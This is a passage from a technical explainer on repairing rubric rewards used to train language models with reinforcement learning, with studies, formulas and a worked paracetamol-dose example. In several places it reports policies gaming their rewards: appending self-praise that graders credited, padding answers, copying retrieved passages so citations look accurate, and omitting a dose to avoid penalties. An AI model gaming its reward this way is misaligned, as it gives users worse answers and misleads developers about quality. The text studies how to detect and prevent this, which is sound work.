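The researchers report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support the claim with an example rather than a count. In the example, a teacher asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the extra criteria writes five jokes, while the policy trained without them follows most jokes with a note on which requirements the joke meets, then prints revised versions of the whole set. Part of this problem was grader error, since the grader gave credit for the self-praise, and a grader trained on experts' verdicts was also less susceptible to it. The two criteria therefore block a known trick but don't cover errors nobody has seen yet.

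Adding a general criterion can also lower the score a developer tracks. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, added the universal requirements from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists to human-written rubrics. The trained policy's score on held-out prompts with human-written rubrics fell from 61.0 to 59.4, and a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the change. But the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 28.0% to 30.3%. One explanation for the drop in rubric score is that the policy padded its responses less and so met fewer content criteria.

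The main drawback of absence criteria is that they need a capable grader. Li and colleagues removed negative criteria from RubricHub because their grader applied them badly. Fan and colleagues' analysis suggests how to measure this problem. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its *reward gain*, which is the average score the grader gives responses that truly meet the criterion minus the average it gives those that don't. When one 7-billion-parameter grader gave yes-or-no verdicts, the gain averaged 0.71 across criteria, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

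Suppose a grader applies a −10 penalty to 60% of answers with an unsafe dose and, wrongly, to 10% of answers with a safe one. The gain, which is the difference between those rates, is 0.5, so the penalty separates the two groups by only 5 points on average. Doubling the weight would restore the intended 10-point difference, but each false alarm would then deduct 20 points instead of 10. A better grader avoids this trade-off and need not be the largest available. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B agreed with their panel on 90% of medical criteria, nearly as often as the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. But most of those were presence criteria, so a developer should test the grader separately on absence criteria.

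Adding accuracy criteria to a rubric about coverage will probably lower its coefficient alpha, which is no reason to remove them.

### Drawing criteria from the policy's own answers

A developer can't foresee every habit a policy will develop, but can add criteria as the habits appear. At each training step, Rezaei and colleagues pair responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version, either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A language model reads each of eight pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After duplicates are removed, this adds about eight criteria to the prompt's rubric.

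In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds that the solid that forms dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks until comparing them produces criteria that separate them.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the added criteria. The table shows the version that used the previous step's policy for comparison.

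| Test | Human-written rubrics only | With criteria added during training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out general prompts, rubric score | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Held-out expert prompts, rubric score | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 36.2 | 38.1 |

The held-out rubrics contain only human-written criteria, so the policy's gain there didn't come from being tested on the added criteria. Much of the AlpacaEval gain disappears after adjusting for length, which suggests the policy still learned to write longer answers. The GPQA gain is about four of the test's 198 questions. Reading responses one at a time worked less well than comparing two. It gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.1 and lowered GPQA accuracy to 33.6.

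Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why adding criteria should help. Let $g_U$ be the training update that the true reward would produce and $g_R$ the update that the rubric produces. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla \log \pi\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The first factor on the right depends on the policy. The second is the total weight of the construct's criteria that are missing from the rubric. If the missing criteria are worth 10 points and the developer correctly adds criteria worth 6 of those points, the upper limit on the error falls by 60%, though the actual error could fall by less. The proof assumes that quality is a weighted sum of criteria, so it doesn't cover qualities such as proportion that depend on the whole response.

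This method adds missing content to the rubric, but only if it appears in at least one response. The instructions forbid the model to introduce criteria from its own knowledge. If no response warns that cold remedies can contain paracetamol, comparing the responses will not add that warning to the rubric.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) partly remove this limit in *DR Tulu* by using web searches. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches the web for each prompt and writes a permanent set of criteria from what it finds. During training, the language model reads the policy's responses and search results, then adds positive criteria that reward useful information the rubric doesn't yet mention and negative criteria that penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved passages word for word to make citations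 look accurate.

The searches seem to help. In a comparison of fixed rubrics, training on rubrics written without a search lowered the model's HealthBench score from 37.5 to 34.8, while training on search-based rubrics raised it slightly to 37.9. In a separate comparison, leaving out the criteria added during training lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. The method doesn't require an expensive model. With Qwen3-8B writing and grading the criteria, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 using GPT-4.1 models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

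To limit computation, Shao and colleagues delete an added criterion when all the current responses get the same score on it, and they keep only the remaining criteria whose scores vary most. A successful penalty, such as the one for copying, can therefore be deleted once no response shows the habit, and the habit can then return. A developer can prevent this for criteria about serious harm by moving them into the permanent set.

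Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops and criterion drift when the rubric and policy change together. Changing the rubric also makes scores from different steps no longer comparable. The developer needs a fixed audit to measure progress, and a record of every criterion used in order to know what the policy was rewarded for.

### Separating excellent answers from very good ones

Criteria from a weak policy's responses may stop being useful as it improves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward most needs to be accurate among the best responses. They place true quality and the rubric score on scales from 0 to 1. After training, the policy's chance of beating its starting version is

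$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,p(u)\,du, \qquad p(u) \propto e^{u/\beta}$$

Here *u* is the rubric score, *Q*(*u*) is the true quality of a response with that score, and *p*(*u*) is the weight on that score, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started. The exponential gives high scores far more weight. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of the scale has 63% of the total weight and the bottom half has less than 1%. Misranking the best responses can therefore ruin the result, while misranking poor ones does little damage.

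The formula assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, which isn't true when a rubric leaves out a criterion. It shows which responses matter most, but not how omitting a criterion causes them to be misranked.

GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. After a pool of responses from strong models is scored with this rubric, GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring responses and revises the criteria to separate them. It then repeats the process. In one example, two strong responses about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the process added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met.

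The researchers compared rubrics revised using "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with rubrics revised using "great" responses, mostly from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version of the rubrics. The last column shows how often the rubric scored the better of two fairly strong responses higher, with ties counted as wrong.

| How the rubric was revised | Medical win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score | Correct choices between stronger responses |
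|---|---|---|---|
| Not revised | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so the win rates can't show what GPT-4.1 overlooks. HealthBench scores also improved, and they are better evidence because physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria.

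This repair mainly adds missing content that distinguishes strong responses from each other. Comparing great responses was less likely to produce new penalties than comparing good ones (43.5% versus 56.5% of such changes), probably because great responses contain fewer obvious mistakes. Two excellent answers about paracetamol will both give 4 grams as the maximum daily dose, so comparing them won't suggest a penalty for answering 8. Developers should therefore use excellent answers to find more strengths to reward and flawed answers to find errors to penalise.

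### Training on random subsets of criteria

Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout requires no new criteria. At each training step it ignores a random share of the rubric, keeping at least three criteria and using the same ones for every response to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns reward only some of the time. A variant called block dropout keeps or drops similarly worded criteria together, so that the trick isn't still rewarded through a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion.

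Dropping half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's HealthBench-Hard score from 28.2 to 30.1, as judged by the stronger grader and averaged over the last 200 of 600 training steps. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions, it raised the score from 50.4 to 57.4. Block dropout added another 0.8 points on HealthBench-Hard and 1.5 on ResearchQA. Nearly all the configurations were run only once.

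To see whether dropout can help with a part that no criterion mentions, let $u_i$ be how far response *i* is above its group's average in total points. If the method drops each criterion with probability *f*, Yang and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i^{\text{full}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between the response's verdict on criterion *k* and the group average. On average, dropout only shrinks the original differences, and GRPO's scaling removes the shrinkage. What remains is noise, which is greatest when a response's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Every term belongs to a listed criterion, so an unlisted quality affects neither expression.

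The same thing happens with the original two-medicines rubric. If dropout keeps three of its five criteria, the criterion about seeing a doctor remains 60% of the time, and the long answer wins. The other 40% of the time, the answers tie. The short answer never wins, because none of the criteria checks for safe doses.

Dropout could still help indirectly by slowing a policy's decline. In the science runs without dropout, every response late in training reached the maximum length. The HealthBench-Hard criteria differed from the training criteria, and the policy trained with half the rubric dropped met 44.0% of those on context-awareness, compared with 31.3% without dropout. Dropout may therefore have helped preserve some qualities that training didn't reward. But the best HealthBench-Hard scores during training were almost equal, at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with it, so a developer who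 stopped training in time, perhaps using the signal from the policy's own probabilities, might have lost little by not using dropout.

Dropping too many criteria also creates temporary omissions. At a 60% dropout rate, the HealthBench-Hard score fell to 27.7, below the result without dropout, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the remaining criteria no longer covered quality well enough. Dropping half the criteria at random would remove a penalty for unsafe doses about half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always apply, but they haven't tested this.

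They also tried POW3R, the reweighting method described earlier. It scored 27.0, again worse than making no change, though this version lacked the fixed totals for each category of criteria that Tyagi and colleagues had used. Both methods change only how strongly training optimizes for the existing criteria.

### Combining scores and capping them

A whole-response judgement can bring in qualities that nobody listed. The developer can average it with the criterion total, using a weight of *a* for the total and 1 − *a* for the judgement. Suppose a judge who hasn't seen the rubric rates the long answer about the two medicines 0.2 and the short one 0.8. The rubric totals are 1.00 and 0.85, so the short answer wins only if

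$$0.85a + 0.8(1-a) > 1.00a + 0.2(1-a)$$

which requires *a* to be below 0.8. In this case the judgement needs more than 20% of the weight. This repair can cover a missing part without naming it, but it also adds the judge's biases to the reward, and nobody can inspect exactly what the reward favours.

Averaging still lets strengths make up for a dangerous mistake, which multiplying partly prevents. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rewrite search queries, using a reward with two parts. In the first, a language model applies a rubric that was based on about 100 expert-graded rewrites and checked against experts' grades before training. The second measures whether the rewrite finds documents containing the answer, then multiplies that result by two gates. One gate falls as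 low as 0.4 if the rewrite loses the question's meaning or names, and the other as low as 0.5 if the rewrite is badly formed. When both gates are at their lowest, a successful search keeps 20% of its retrieval credit.

The combined reward improved two measures of retrieval by up to 6% and 6.7% over simpler rewards. This supports finer scoring more than the gates, because the simpler rewards often gave every response in a group the same score. Scores differed within 44% of groups under the combined reward, but within only 6.5% under a yes-or-no reward. The gates also don't affect the rubric half of the reward, so a faulty rewrite can still earn points there.

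A stricter rule rewards only responses that meet every criterion. He et al. got an average of 58.1 on their benchmark with that rule and 53.6 when they rewarded the share of criteria met. They report 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two, although the three category scores they give for it average 52.8. The benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favours the strict rule. Rewarding the share of criteria met did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 versus 56.4).

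Strict rules can also leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If each of *G* responses has a probability *p* of passing, the chance that all pass or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bansal and colleagues calculate that with *p* = 0.1 and eight responses, this happens 43% of the time, and GRPO then gets no signal. Capping the score only for serious errors is a reasonable compromise. Unsafe answers can't score above the cap, and the scores of safe answers still vary with how many criteria they meet.

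### How testers widen an assessment

Educational testers often widen the set of tasks instead of lengthening the marking scheme. *The CBAL Summative Writing Assessment* (Deane, Fowles and colleagues, 2011) describes a draft test for eighth-graders from the Educational Testing Service. It has four designs, spread over the school year: a review of literary work, a persuasive memorandum, an expository report and a persuasive essay. Each focuses on a different skill, because someone who explains well may still be poor at answering an opposing argument. The designers also wanted students to learn something worthwhile by preparing for the test. This is a plausible defence against score inflation, but checking it would require scores from after schools had spent years preparing for the test.

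For the two medicines, one prompt could ask for advice, a second could ask the model to correct a leaflet that recommends 8 grams, and a third could ask for a two-sentence answer for a worried patient. Dose safety is hard to skip when correcting the leaflet, and padding is easy to spot in a two-sentence answer. Each format needs its own prompts and criteria, so adding formats on a fixed budget leaves fewer prompts for each skill and makes its score less reliable.

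A global rating can add information to a clinical checklist, as it did in the surgical examination described earlier. It takes little extra effort when an expert is already watching, but an RL run has no such expert. Candidates and developers also can't trace a low global rating to a particular criterion.

In *comparative judgement*, experts see two whole scripts at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model, based on work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, turns many such choices into a scale. In a common version, the probability that script A beats script B is

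$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_A-q_B)}}$$

where *q* is a script's estimated quality. A script one unit better than another should win 73% of the time. The method can reward anything the judges notice, but reliability depends on how many comparisons they make. If each of 100 answers appears in ten comparisons, the judges must make 500 choices. Comparing every pair in a GRPO group of 16 responses would take 120 choices for one prompt. That is practical only with model judges, so human comparisons are better suited to audits. The scale gives no reasons, and judges should record theirs so that the developer can turn them into criteria.

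Testers also send unusual cases to people, as ETS does with essays flagged by its nonsense detector. A training run with 10,000 prompts, 16 responses to each and five passes through the data produces 800,000 responses. If a developer flags one in a thousand and a pharmacist spends three minutes on each, the review takes 40 hours. Useful flags include a sudden increase in length or a large disagreement between the rubric and a judge that scores the whole response. The pharmacist should also read a random sample, since the flags can miss the same errors as the rubric. Correcting those 800 scores would barely affect training, so the main benefit comes from adding criteria to the rubric for the faults the pharmacist finds.

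### Repairing the two-medicines rubric

The table applies these repairs one after another, using the HealthBench formula. It assumes that the grader makes no errors, that the long answer contains padding, and that neither answer gives a limit for ibuprofen or mentions cold remedies.

| Change to the rubric | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20/20 = 1.00 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Replace "Gives a daily maximum for paracetamol" with "Gives 4 grams as the usual adult daily maximum for paracetamol" (+5) | 15/20 = 0.75 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
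| Add "Recommends or allows more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day" (−10) | 5/20 = 0.25 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Add "Includes a passage that would not help the patient decide what to do" (−4) | 1/20 = 0.05 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Add "Gives 1,200 mg as the usual adult daily maximum for ibuprofen without medical advice" (+4) and "Warns that some cold remedies contain paracetamol" (+3) | 1/27 = 0.04 | 17/27 = 0.63 |
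| Cap the score at 0.20 if the answer recommends or allows more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Rewording one criterion is enough to reverse the ranking of the two answers. In a GRPO group containing only these two, the long answer's advantage falls from +1 to −1 after the first change. The later changes matter only when the group contains other answers. The drop in the short answer's score to 0.63 is also useful, because it leaves room to reward an answer that adds what is missing.

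The cap changes neither score here, but it is needed for a better-written dangerous answer. Suppose a concise answer meets every positive criterion but gives 8 grams as the paracetamol maximum. Without the cap, it scores (22 − 10)/27 = 0.44, which is higher than the 11/27 = 0.41 for a safe but sparse answer that says only that the medicines can be taken together and that the maximum is 4 grams. With the cap, the dangerous answer scores 0.20 and ranks below the safe one.

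The repaired rubric has a new weakness, because it can reward silence. An otherwise perfect answer that leaves out the paracetamol maximum scores 22/27 = 0.81. If the policy gives a maximum instead, it scores 1.00 when the figure is right and 0.20 when it is dangerously high. Let *q* be the probability that it is right. Giving the figure earns more on average only if

$$q + 0.20(1-q) > 0.81$$

so *q* must be above about 0.77. A policy that would be right 70% of the time can score higher by not answering part of the patient's question. Silence may be safer at that level of accuracy, but the policy then gets less practice at stating the correct dose. False alarms from the grader would make silence even more attractive.

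Raising the 4-gram criterion from +5 to +10 lowers the threshold to 0.61 but encourages more guesses. Another option is to train the policy on medicine facts before using the cap. Either way, the next audit should count how often answers leave out a dose the patient asked for.

### Matching the repair to the gap

| Gap in the rubric | Check that can find it | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing penalises a false or harmful claim | Insert the claim into sound answers and see whether the score falls | An absence criterion that names the error, with a cap if the error is serious |
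| Some answers include something valuable that earns no credit | Compare pairs of answers from the current and earlier policies | A criterion based on the difference |
| No answer includes something the user needs | Ask experts for independent lists before they see the rubric | A criterion from the experts' lists or a reliable reference |
| The rubric ignores proportion, coherence or another quality of the whole response | Have judges without the rubric compare high-scoring answers | A criterion about the whole response, or a whole-response rating in the reward |
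| Very good and excellent answers tie | Compare the rubric's choices with experts' choices among the best answers | Criteria drawn from pairs of strong, varied answers |
| An important criterion can't change which answer wins | Damage that part of an answer and see whether it still wins | A larger weight, or a cap that other points can't offset |
| The policy develops a bad habit during training | Apply held-out criteria and read answers from successive checkpoints | A new criterion that stays in the rubric after the habit disappears |
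| The prompts cover only part of the ability | Compare them with the situations listed in the construct's definition | More task formats and situations |
| The policy exploits a few listed criteria | Have a stronger grader apply the same rubric throughout training | A better training grader, and possibly Rubric Dropout with safety criteria exempt |
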